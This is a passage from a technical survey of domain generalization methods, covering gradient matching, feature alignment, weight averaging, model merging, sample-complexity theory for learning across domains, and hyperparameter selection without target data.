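The largest gain is on CivilComments, but reweighting the groups reached 66.2% there, so gradient matching may account for less than half of the gain. Shi and colleagues describe Fish as similar to the best method on iWildCam, but another method scored 32.8 and the benchmark's own pooled run scored 31.0. They acknowledge that Fish struggles when there are many domains, as in iWildCam and Amazon.

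### Matching the spread of gradients

Two domains can have the same average gradient while the gradients of individual examples vary much more in one than in the other. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, therefore compute a gradient for every example and take the variance of each component within each domain. With $v_e$ for domain $e$'s list of variances and $\bar v$ for the average list, the objective is

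$$\frac1m\sum_eR_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_e\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2.$$

Fishr's link to REx is clearest in the gradient for the constant term. In a binary classifier trained with log loss, an example's gradient for this term is the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1). If these gradients average to zero within a domain, their variance is the domain's mean squared error. On Colored MNIST, a colour rule that gives its chosen label a probability of 85% has a mean squared error of 0.16 in the first training domain and 0.09 in the second. A digit rule that gives its chosen label a probability of 75% has an error of 0.19 in both, so Fishr's penalty on this component is zero. Fishr therefore includes a form of V-REx, and it presumably has the same trouble with domains whose labels are unequally noisy.

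The other components make Fishr sensitive to curvature, because gradient variance approximates how sharply the loss bends in each direction. If the loss is nearly flat in one domain and steep in another, a small change in the weights could barely affect the loss in the first but greatly increase it in the second. In a Colored MNIST experiment, Fishr made the risks and curvatures of the two domains nearly equal.

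Storing a separate gradient for every example is impractical for a large network, so Ramé and colleagues usually apply the penalty only to the last layer. This added 2.7% to the training time on PACS and 6.5% on DomainNet, which is larger and has 345 classes. They estimate that Fish multiplies the training time by the number of domains. Restricting the penalty can also improve accuracy. On the OfficeHome image dataset, applying IGA, which penalizes differences between the domains' average gradients, to the whole network cut accuracy from 66.4% to 56.9%, but applying it only to the last layer raised accuracy to 67.2%. Penalizing the whole network may hurt accuracy because the early layers need to respond differently to photographs and drawings.

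On Colored MNIST, with settings that earlier work had tuned for IRM, Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 67.2% for V-REx and 14.0% for pooled training. Ramé and colleagues' main experiment used DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets in which every method uses the same networks and gets the same amount of tuning. With settings chosen using target-domain data, Fishr averaged 70.8% and pooled training 68.7%. Three quarters of that gain came from Colored MNIST. With settings chosen using only training-domain data, the averages were 67.1% and 66.6%, and Fishr no longer solved Colored MNIST.

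*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* gives a theoretical reason for matching gradients across domains. In the family of domains it defines, a model that predicts from the causes of the label has the same gradients in every domain. But matching gradients is only a heuristic for finding such a model, since a network that memorizes its training data also has matching gradients, all near zero.

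### Making the features look alike

An older approach tries to make the domains indistinguishable inside the network. Domain-adversarial training, known as DANN, adds a second classifier $d$ that tries to identify the domain from the features $\Phi(x)$. The feature extractor learns to help the label classifier $w$ and mislead the domain classifier:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\Big[\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(d\circ\Phi)\Big]$$

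Here $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain classifier's loss. The extra classifier is usually small and is not used after training, but the two opposing goals can make training unstable. CORAL avoids these opposing goals by penalizing the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the feature covariance matrices, $\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(Z_A)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z_B)\rVert_F^2$ for domains $A$ and $B$.

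Both methods have a problem when labels occur at different rates in different distributions. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 40% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them must diagnose the disease in the same share of patients, $q$, at each. Its error rates are at least $|q-0.1|$ and $|q-0.4|$, which add up to at least 30 percentage points, however informative the images are. In general, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in disease rates.

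CORAL imposes a weaker constraint but has a similar problem. A feature that equals 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones has a variance of 0.09 at the first hospital and 0.24 at the second, so CORAL penalizes it even though it is a perfect predictor. If the second hospital's disease rate were 90%, the variances would be equal and CORAL would not penalize the feature.

Alignment can also fail when label frequencies are equal across domains. In both training domains of Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red, so colour has the same distribution in each and aligning the features doesn't require removing it. Ramé and colleagues explain that alignment methods of this kind ignore the label, while only colour's relation to the label changes between domains. DANN showed the same weakness in the spiral experiment, where it could align the domains using only shortcuts. Aligning the features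 separately within each class avoids the conflict over label frequencies, but a version of DANN that does this averaged 65.6% accuracy on DomainBed, compared with 66.1% for ordinary DANN and 66.6% for pooled training.

### Averaging weights within one run and across runs

Weight averaging needs no penalty. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights after every step of a single pooled training run, starting when the loss on held-out training-domain data stops improving and ending when that loss has clearly begun to rise. Stochastic weight averaging, an older method, usually averaged fewer than ten sets of weights and did not account for overfitting.

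Averaging tends to move the model from the edge of a low-loss region towards its centre, where small changes in the weights matter less. Cha and colleagues connect this kind of flatness to the target with a bound for losses between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{target}}(\theta)\;<\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho}\hat R_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta)\;+\;\frac{1}{2m}\sum_e\mathrm{Div}(P_e,P_{\text{target}})\;+\;\text{a sampling term}$$

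The first term is the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, so it is small in a flat region. The second term measures how far the target is from the training domains, and averaging weights can't reduce it. If the training domains are photographs and the target consists of sketches, the inputs hardly overlap and this term alone is close to 1, the largest possible loss. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for an input is the same in every domain, which excludes concept shift. The bound gives a reason to prefer flat solutions, but no useful guarantee for large shifts.

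SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy over DomainBed's five collections of real images, compared with 63.3% for pooled training with the same ResNet-50 network. The improvement was largest on DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.5%.

DiWA, from *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), averages the final weights of independent runs. If $M$ models have errors with variance $v$ and a covariance $c$ between models, the variance of their average is

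$$\frac{v}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,c.$$

With 18 models and $c=0.5v$, the variance is $0.53v$, so more varied models would help more than additional similar ones. The formula applies to averaged predictions, and averaging weights approximates this only if the models' weights are close together. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the models share, such as a reliance on colour. The paper links the variance to "diversity shift", in which the target contains new kinds of input, and the shared error to "correlation shift", in which a feature's relation to the label changes.

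The models must also lie in one connected low-loss region. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ by adding two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. Swapping the units gives a second network with identical outputs. But averaging the two networks' weights combines an input weight of 1 with one of −1 in each unit, which gives 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every $x$. Two networks trained from different random starts can differ in this way. Starting every run from the same pretrained network usually keeps the units in corresponding positions, although very long or aggressive fine-tuning could move the models too far apart.

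Once trained, DiWA runs as fast as a single model, but training 18 models takes 18 times as much compute. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, try to get the same benefit from one training run. At every training step, Mixout temporarily replaces a random selection of the network's weights with their pretrained values. They found that surprisingly high replacement rates worked best, 80% for ResNet-50 and 90% for the vision transformer ViT-S/16. In ResNet-50 they replace whole convolutional filters, because neighbouring weights carry overlapping information.

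A mixed network takes each weight from the fine-tuned network $\theta$ with probability $p$ and from the pretrained network $\theta_0$ otherwise, so the average of all the mixed networks is $\theta_0+p(\theta-\theta_0)$. When $\theta-\theta_0$ is small, this averaged network's predictions are close to the average prediction of the mixed networks, so it can replace them all. Training also takes less compute, since weights set to their pretrained values need no gradients.

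| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.8% | 65.4% | 1 |
| DiWA, 18 runs | 69.0% | 67.1% | 18 |
| Averaging the predictions of 18 models | 68.8% | 67.0% | 18 |
| High-rate Mixout | 69.1% | 66.3% | about 0.7 |

These are averages over the same five datasets. With ResNet-50, Mixout's advantage over pooling came mainly from TerraIncognita, a version of the camera-trap data, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%. Mixout did slightly worse than pooling on two of the other four datasets. With ViT-S/16, Mixout gained a little over half as much as DiWA.

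### Models trained on separate domains

SWAD, DiWA and Mixout train on the pooled data from all domains. Another approach is to train a separate model on each domain and then combine the models, as magging does for linear regressions. For networks fine-tuned from a common start $\theta_0$, the simplest merged model is $\theta_0+\sum_e w_e(\theta_e-\theta_0)$, where $\theta_e$ is the network fine-tuned on domain $e$ and the coefficients $w_e$ add up to 1.

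*Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) tests merged models on a domain that none of them trained on. It finds that weight changes from different domains overlap more than those from different tasks usually do. This overlap can help if the changes point the same way, but opposing changes cancel, which may be why the paper looks for a better method than plain averaging.

The last layer may need separate treatment. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) merges models for medical images by averaging the feature extractors but selecting among the classification layers, because these layers are more domain-specific. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and merges models across both domains and training steps.

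D3G, by Yao and co-authors, combines predictions instead of weights. It trains a predictor $f_e$ for each domain and weights them at test time by how closely the target is related to each:

$$f(x)=\sum_e\beta_e\,f_e(x),\qquad \beta_e\ge0,\quad\sum_e\beta_e=1$$

Suppose two hospitals' predictors give a patient disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Equal weights give 0.6, but if the new hospital is much more like the first, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.75. Weighting predictors by their domain's similarity to the target keeps relations that hold only in some domains, which an invariant predictor would discard. It requires information about the target, such as its location, that predicts which relations hold there. On Colored MNIST no such weights would help, because the predictors for both training domains rely on colour, and so does every average of them.

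### Domain labels or better averaging

The table compares the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on DomainBed's five collections of real images. The first column of scores combines Ramé and colleagues' results, tuned on the training domains, with those of Cha and colleagues. The second comes from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues.

| Method | Uses domain labels in training | Earlier comparisons | 2025 comparison |
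|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| AND-mask | Yes | 62.0% | |
| DANN | Yes | 62.6% | |
| Fish | Yes | 63.9% | |
| Fishr | Yes | 64.0% | |
| CORAL | Yes | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| SWAD | No | 66.9% | |
| SWAD with CORAL | Yes | 67.3% | |
| DiWA | No | | 69.0% |
| High-rate Mixout | No | | 69.1% |

On these datasets, most of the improvement doesn't depend on domain labels. Without domain labels, SWAD gained 3.6 points over pooling, and adding CORAL gained another 0.4. CORAL alone gained 1.3 points in the earlier comparison but lost about half a point in the later one. The two pooled scores differ by 4.5 points, more than any method's gain, so the training set-up evidently matters as much as the choice of method.

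Domain labels do matter in some cases, as an experiment by Shi and colleagues shows. They ran Fish again with examples grouped at random, so that it aligned gradients between arbitrary batches:

| Dataset | Pooled training | Fish, random groups | Fish, true domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, ten domains | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| FMoW | 31.7% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
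| PACS | 85.5% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 66.5% | 68.6% |

The true domains were essential for the coloured shapes and accounted for the whole gain on OfficeHome. On FMoW, random groups gave about two thirds of the gain, although the differences are within the reported uncertainty. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, the choice of grouping made no difference.

Gradient agreement can also act as an ordinary regularizer when no domain labels are available. Parascandolo and colleagues treated each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as its own domain, and the AND-mask prevented a network from memorizing random labels.

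It is less clear that flatness explains the gains from averaging. Averaging the predictions of 18 separate models does almost as well as averaging their weights, although it doesn't produce a single flat solution, so reducing the models' individual errors may matter more. Penalizing the weights' distance from their pretrained values raised ResNet-50's accuracy on OfficeHome by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 for Mixout, so keeping the weights near those values isn't enough by itself.

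DomainBed also favours averaging because, as Ramé and colleagues note, its real datasets mostly contain new kinds of images rather than reversed correlations like the one in Colored MNIST, where averaging pooled models would not help.

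## When any rule can beat pooled training, and how many domains it takes

On DomainBed's real images, domain labels added little to what weight averaging achieved without them. A short argument suggests why. Suppose the training domains and the target are all random draws from one population of domains, and the goal is a low average risk over that population. A model $f$ that receives only the input treats that input the same way in every domain. Its average risk is therefore its risk on $\bar P$, the mixture of all the domains in the population:

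$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[R_D(f)\big]=R_{\bar P}(f)$$

Pooled training with equal weight on each domain estimates the right-hand side directly. With enough domains and data and a flexible enough model, it reaches the lowest average risk that any input-only model can have. A rule that uses domain labels can beat pooled training if data are scarce, if the goal is something other than average risk, or if the target comes from outside the population. A model can also do better if it receives information about the domain at prediction time.

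### How fast pooling approaches the best model

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound how far pooled training falls short when data are limited. Suppose there are $k$ training domains with $n$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1. Let $C_N$ be the Rademacher complexity of the class of models, which measures how strongly the losses of some model in the class can correlate with $N$ random signs. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the average risk of the pooled model on new domains exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

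$$2C_{kn}+2C_k+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2kn}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

More examples per domain shrink only the terms that contain $kn$. With 20 domains, unlimited data in each and 90% confidence, the last term alone is 0.61, which makes the bound nearly useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 740 domains. The real shortfall may be far smaller than the bound, but collecting more data from the same few domains doesn't increase the number of domains sampled.

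Li and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a rival to pooling should prove either that it converges faster or that its models extrapolate to new domains. Proving extrapolation probably requires assumptions about how the data arise, such as the causal assumptions behind IRM. Their conclusion doesn't establish that pooling is optimal. They later expanded the paper as *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, with Gouk as first author. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) cite that version for formal settings in which general-purpose methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling.

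The 2022 bound assumes random draws from one population and a goal of low average risk, but allows both covariate shift and concept shift. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that the later version assumes covariate shift. They also object that such bounds treat domains like ordinary data points and ignore the distances between them. Their own bound depends partly on how close each domain is to the average domain.

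A model with a low average risk can still do very badly in some domains. Li and colleagues therefore add a bound for individual domains. In at least 90% of them, the risk is no more than three standard deviations above the average. If a model's risk has an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across the population of domains, it stays at or below 0.30 in at least nine domains out of ten. This bound seems to favour V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the training risks, but Li and colleagues point out that a low variance across the training domains doesn't guarantee a low variance across the population. With only two or three training domains, a low training variance is very weak evidence of a low population variance.

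### When the model needs to know the domain

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of concept shift in which the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether a sentence is positive, and a model that reads only the sentence can't agree with both. The paper proposes giving the model metadata, such as the annotator's age, as an extra input in both training and prediction.

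Using metadata along with the input provably lowers the smallest achievable error rate by at least $c\epsilon/2$ under two conditions. First, for every input and every value of the metadata, the probability of the most likely label exceeds that of the second most likely by at least $c$. Second, two independent draws of the metadata for the same input lead to different best predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$.

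Consider two equally common types of annotator whose usual labels match on 70% of sentences and are opposite on the other 30%. Each annotator gives their type's usual label 90% of the time. The best input-only model has an error rate of 10% on the agreed sentences and 50% on the disputed ones, or 22% overall. A model that knows the annotator's type has an error rate of 10% throughout, a gain of 12 percentage points. The theorem guarantees a gain of 6 points, because $c=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.15$ (half of 30%, since two random annotators are of different types half the time).

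Group DRO, REx and IRM can't obtain this gain, because they use domain labels only in training. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a sentiment dataset with five possible labels, whose annotators often disagree. Pooled training and group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM reached 48.1%. Adding the annotators' demographic profiles to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. D3G, which uses the same profiles to weight separate predictors, reached only 54.2%. The jump to 90.5% would mean that the profiles account for most of the disagreement, which is surprising, so the result needs independent replication.

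A test on Amazon reviews gave a smaller gain. The model predicted star ratings for reviews by people who weren't in the training data, and the metadata were 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Many researchers would call this domain adaptation, because it uses unlabelled data from the target domain.

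If one classifier is the best possible in every domain, metadata can't lower the smallest achievable error rate, but it may still help a model too simple to represent that classifier. The results on PACS, where a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, roughly fit this. A text description of the style raised accuracy by 0.4, 1.4 and 1.6 points with features from small versions of three pretrained image networks, and by 0, 0.2 and 0.8 points with the large versions.

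### Low error on every observed domain

A hospital network that will use a model only at its existing sites has the easiest problem, called multi-distribution learning. The goal is to find one model that does well on each of $k$ given distributions. This resembles the goal of group DRO, but researchers also study how many labelled examples the task requires.

The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of models, which measures the class's flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no way. For example, the class of rules that call a patient ill when one measurement exceeds a cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can label the lower of two measurements ill and the higher one healthy. The number of examples needed to learn from a single distribution is roughly proportional to $d$.

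Learning each of the $k$ domains separately would take about $kd$ examples. Recent work on multi-distribution learning, which *Rural Readiness* attributes to Zhang and colleagues, reduces this to about $k+d$, for fixed accuracy and ignoring logarithmic factors. Roughly, the domains can share the examples needed to learn a model, and each additional domain needs only enough data to check whether the model does badly there.

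### New domains from the same population

If the model will also serve new sites, the number of domains is a separate limit. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some model in the class has a tolerable error rate in every domain of the population. They look for a model whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ in all but a small share of new domains, a stricter goal than low average error.

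A toy example shows how pooled training can select a model that fails in many new domains. One model has an error rate of 30% in every domain. Another has no errors in half the domains and an error rate of 50% in the rest, so its average is 25%. Pooled training selects the second model because its average is lower. If 30% is the highest acceptable error rate, that model fails in half of all new domains, and adding more training domains doesn't change the choice.

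The number of domains needed depends on how many patterns of success and failure the models in the class can produce across domains. A set of domains is "shattered" if, however it is divided in two, some model in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in one part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The margin $\alpha$ separates clear success from clear failure. Shattering two hospitals requires a model that does well at both, one that does well only at the first, one that does well only at the second, and one that does badly at both. The domain shattering dimension $G$ is the size of the largest shattered set, like the VC dimension but with domains in place of inputs.

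A set of $G$ domains has $2^G$ such patterns, so a class of 1,000 models has a domain shattering dimension of at most 9. In general, $G$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$ but can be much lower. If all the domains are similar in a suitable sense, $G$ is 1 even when the class is very flexible.

The algorithm in the proof picks the model with the lowest worst-domain error on the training data, as group DRO does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

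$$\frac{G\log^2 k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

This requires an accurate estimate of every model's error in each training domain, and a model in the class whose error is comfortably below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a class with $G=5$ needs about 50 training domains to keep failures to 10% of new domains; with 20, failures could reach 25%. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, though their proof slightly enlarges the family of domains and uses a stricter threshold.

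The guarantee is still only about random draws from the same population. It doesn't protect a particular hospital that belongs to the failing 10%.

### Adversarially chosen domains

*Rural Readiness* drops the assumption of a common population. Its motivating example is a diagnostic model trained at large, well-funded hospitals and then used in rural areas with little data. An adversary may choose both the training domains and the target. The paper assumes only that some model in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ in every training domain.

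With no restriction on the target, no method can promise a low error, so the paper asks for the best that the evidence allows. Each training domain eliminates the hypotheses (candidate models) whose error there exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Those that remain are the benchmark. On any target $T$, the learned model $\hat f$ must do about as well as the worst survivor:

$$R_T(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\,:\,R_e(f)\le\beta\ \text{for all } e}\;R_T(f)\;+\;\varepsilon$$

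Here risk means error rate, $e$ ranges over the training domains, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. Any survivor meets this standard, so the task is to find one.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which hypotheses the training domains eliminate. In Colored MNIST, suppose the only hypotheses are the colour rule and the digit rule, and $\beta$ is 26%. The two usual training domains eliminate neither rule. The worse of the two on the target is the colour rule, with an error of 90%, so the guarantee is almost worthless. A third training domain in which colour is wrong 30% of the time would eliminate the colour rule and improve the guarantee to 25% plus $\varepsilon$.

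Finding a survivor takes on the order of $kd$ examples in the worst case, far more than the $k+d$ for observed domains. The proof builds a class of hypotheses in which each source exposes different mistakes. A version with 20 sources, $\alpha=10\%$ and $\beta=20\%$ works as follows:

1. Each input is a long list of yes-or-no entries, and each hypothesis predicts the label by copying one entry.
2. One entry, $t$, is wrong 10% of the time in every source.
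3. The remaining entries form 20 equal blocks, one for each source. An entry is wrong 25% of the time in the source that matches its block and 10% of the time in the others.
4. In the target, entry $t$ is always right and every other entry is a coin flip.

Only $t$ remains, and a learner has to identify it to do well on the target. Only data from source 7, for example, can rule out the entries in block 7, because those entries look as good as $t$ on every other source. The learner therefore has to search separately in each of the 20 sources. Each search takes about $d$ examples, which the other searches can't use.

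The same example shows why low error on the training domains isn't enough. A majority vote of three entries from different blocks is wrong at most 5.5% of the time in any source if the entries' errors are independent, as the construction requires. The vote beats $t$ in all 20 sources but is wrong half the time on the target. A multi-distribution learner could return this vote and still satisfy its objective. If every such vote also belonged to the class of hypotheses, the vote would be a survivor too, and the benchmark would be weaker. *Rural Readiness* shows that the less demanding $k+d$ result would then apply, provided that $\beta>2\alpha$.

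### Allowing a few failures

The requirement falls sharply if a hypothesis can exceed the threshold on up to a share $\gamma$ of the $k$ training domains and still count as a survivor. The learner then only has to reject hypotheses that fail on more than $\gamma k$ domains, and each of these has a reasonable chance of failing on a randomly chosen domain.

One of the paper's two algorithms uses this fact. It repeatedly picks a domain at random, draws a small batch of examples and records which hypotheses have an error above $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ on that batch, then returns the hypothesis with the fewest such failures. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and $1/4$, the number of examples it needs grows as $d/\gamma$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the error thresholds and the confidence level, and for a fixed $\gamma$ it does not depend on the number of domains.

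With a finite number of domains, the saving comes in steps. The factor that multiplies $d$ is

$$B=\left\lfloor\frac{k}{\lfloor\gamma k\rfloor+1}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down. The table gives the requirement for $k=20$ and $d=100$, without constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Growth | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on all the observed domains | $k+d$ | 120 |
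| Any target, survivors may not fail on any domain | $kd$ | 2,000 |
| Any target, $\gamma=1\%$ (no failures allowed in practice) | $Bd$, $B=20$ | 2,000 |
| Any target, $\gamma=5\%$ (one failure) | $Bd$, $B=10$ | 1,000 |
| Any target, $\gamma=25\%$ (five failures) | $Bd$, $B=3$ | 300 |

A tolerance of 1% makes no difference with 20 domains, because 1% of 20 is less than one domain. With 1,000 domains, the strict requirement would be 100,000 examples, while the requirement at $\gamma=25\%$ would still be 300. These numbers are useful only for comparing how the requirements grow with the number of domains. The results for adversarial targets also include a factor of $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)^2$, which is 20 when $\alpha=10\%$ and $\beta=20\%$.

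The saving weakens the guarantee, because a larger set of surviving hypotheses can include a worse one. Suppose five of the 20 hospitals are small and the rest are large. At $\gamma=25\%$, a hypothesis that fails at all five small hospitals still survives. If the target is a small rural clinic, those five failures are probably the best evidence, and the relaxed benchmark excludes them. Relaxation makes more sense when a few sources are faulty than when a few resemble the target.

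### A few labelled examples from the target

In the worst case, a labelled sample from the rural clinic doesn't reduce the need for data from elsewhere unless it is large enough to learn from the target alone. That takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 10,000 for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If every survivor is perfect on the target, it takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$, or 1,000.

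The reason is that the hard class can contain about $2^{100}$ hypotheses when $d=100$, and a small sample isn't enough to identify the right one if its advantage on the target is small. The result is much less discouraging when other evidence has already narrowed the choice to a few models. Twenty labelled target images would usually be enough to choose between the colour rule and the digit rule, because their error rates on the target are so far apart.

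### More domains or more examples from each

Suppose a fixed model has an average error rate of about 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between domains. With 100 test examples from each of 20 domains, the estimated average has a standard error of 2.4 points. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same domains reduces this only to 2.3, while spreading the original 2,000 examples over 200 domains reduces it to 1.1. This calculation is about measuring a model, not training one, but the bound from Li and colleagues has the same structure.

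*Rural Readiness* gives a more precise trade-off for training. When domains are random draws from one population, its method needs a number of domains that depends on $G$ and a total number of labelled examples that depends on $d$. For $G=5$, $d=100$ and a goal of at most about 10% failures among new domains, the method needs 50 domains and 1,000 examples, an average of 20 per domain, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis by Dwork, Hu and Shao uses about 100 examples in each domain, or 5,000 in total, because it estimates every hypothesis's error in every domain.

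Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a different rule, under which the number of examples needed per domain would fall in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a minimum that grows with $d$. The proof appears to contain an error. It assumes that one model trained on all the domains fits them at least as well, on average, as a separate model trained on each, but it is the separate models that fit at least as well. For a counterexample, suppose two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels. Any single model then has an average error of 50%, while the best model for each domain has none. Under Zheng's bound, this difference should vanish as data accumulate. If one model in the class is the best possible in every domain, the bound holds, but only because the quantity on its left side is never positive.

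Extra domains helped in some experiments but not in others. With enough domains, pooled training learned the coloured shapes that Shi and colleagues used, but adding a second source didn't help with the retinal photographs and often made results worse with the chest X-rays. The theory doesn't rule out such exceptions, because it concerns domains drawn at random from a population, whereas these medical researchers combined the few public collections that existed.

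### Assumptions a practitioner can check

The easiest assumption to check is that one model can do well in every training domain. If a model has an error of 12% or less on new examples from each domain, the assumption holds with $\alpha=12\%$, apart from sampling error. If its error is higher in some domain, the assumption could still be true, because training might have missed a better model.

One can look for posterior drift by asking several annotators to label the same examples, or by training the model with and without metadata. The second method needs test domains that weren't used in training. Otherwise the model might use the metadata to recognize a familiar domain, which wouldn't help in a new one.

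Nobody can verify from the training data alone that the target comes from the same population as the training domains. Holding out hospitals at random tests how well a model transfers between hospitals like those in the dataset, but if they are all urban, the test reveals little about rural ones. Unlabelled inputs from the target can show that its patients or equipment look different, but not whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

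Unlabelled target inputs also allow a rough check on the benchmark of survivors. One can train several models that meet the error threshold in every source, preferably with different features or architectures, and compare their predictions on the target inputs. With a yes-or-no label, exactly one of two models is wrong wherever they disagree, so if they disagree on 30% of the inputs, at least one has an error of 15% or more. Agreement is less informative because all the models may rely on the same shortcut.

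The domain shattering dimension is much harder to determine. A table of many models' errors in many domains can give a lower limit. For example, if the models show all eight patterns of clear success and failure on some set of three domains, the dimension is at least 3. An upper limit requires knowing every model in the class and every domain in the population. For a large neural network, the formulas can therefore indicate whether to collect more domains or more examples, but not how many domains will be enough.

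## Tuning without target data and what the benchmarks show

Every aggregation rule has settings to choose, mainly the strength of the penalty, when to switch it on, and when to stop training. These settings can matter more than the rule itself. On Colored MNIST, for example, V-REx learns either the colour or the digit, depending on the strength and timing of its penalty.

The usual way to choose settings is to try several and keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples like those it will meet in use. An unseen target provides no such examples, and held-out examples from the training domains can favour the wrong model. On Colored MNIST, a model that predicts from the colour is right on 85% of these examples, compared with 75% for one that predicts from the digit. Choosing the most accurate model therefore means choosing a weak penalty, which turns V-REx back into pooled training.

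### Three ways to choose the settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. Its benchmark, DomainBed, compares three such procedures.

Training-domain validation holds out part of each training domain (20% in DomainBed), merges these parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the target resembles the training domains.

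For each choice of settings, leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model per training domain, holding out that domain's data, and averages the models' accuracies on the held-out domains. It then retrains on all the training domains with the settings that had the best average. The method assumes that the training and target domains come from one population. With $m$ training domains, it takes about $m$ times as much compute as training one model per choice of settings, and each validation model trains on one domain fewer than the final model. This is a serious problem with two training domains, because each validation model then trains on only one, where the variance of the risks is zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the procedure can't tune V-REx.

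Target validation picks the model that does best on labelled examples from the target distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and don't accept it as a valid benchmarking method. They limit it to 20 evaluations on target data, one for each combination of hyperparameters, and don't allow target data to be used to decide when to stop training.

Tuning on the target overstates a method's performance because it uses labels that the user is supposed not to have and favors settings that scored well by chance. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers several times with identical settings and different random seeds. On TerraIncognita, a camera-trap dataset, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.25 percentage points across these runs. If 20 combinations of settings were equally good and their accuracies varied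 by this much, the best of the 20 would on average score 4.2 points above their mean. In DomainBed, choosing settings by target accuracy raised the accuracy of pooled training on TerraIncognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. The two studies trained their networks differently, but chance could easily explain a large part of that gain.

Some researchers disagree about which tuning procedure is realistic. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that practitioners are unlikely to use a model without checking it on at least a little target data, so tuning on the target is closer to real practice. This is true of many projects, but a comparison that allows target tuning should give pooled training the same labelled examples for both training and tuning. A small sample also can't reliably separate settings that perform similarly. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points,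 too large to choose between two penalty strengths whose accuracies differ by 2 points.

Tuning on target data is still common. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), for example, selects its models this way and openly compares this to consulting an oracle. Its results can be compared only with those of other methods tuned the same way.

Another option is to tune on a different dataset whose domains are all available, as Krueger and colleagues did when they set REx's penalty on one control task and tested it on two others. This works only if the best settings carry over between problems. A user with unlabelled target inputs could instead predict each model's accuracy, for example from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current predictors fail when a strong spurious correlation defines the groups in the target. On separate object categories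 from PACS, without such a correlation, the predicted and true rankings of models had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The predictors therefore seem least reliable in the cases IRM and REx were designed for.

### Whether leaving out domains gives better choices

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real problem more closely than validation on merged data, so it might choose better settings. Zaveri tested this with 64 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, on each task. The proposed rule first kept the 16 combinations with the highest accuracy on merged validation data. It then chose the one with the highest score, calculated as the average accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains.

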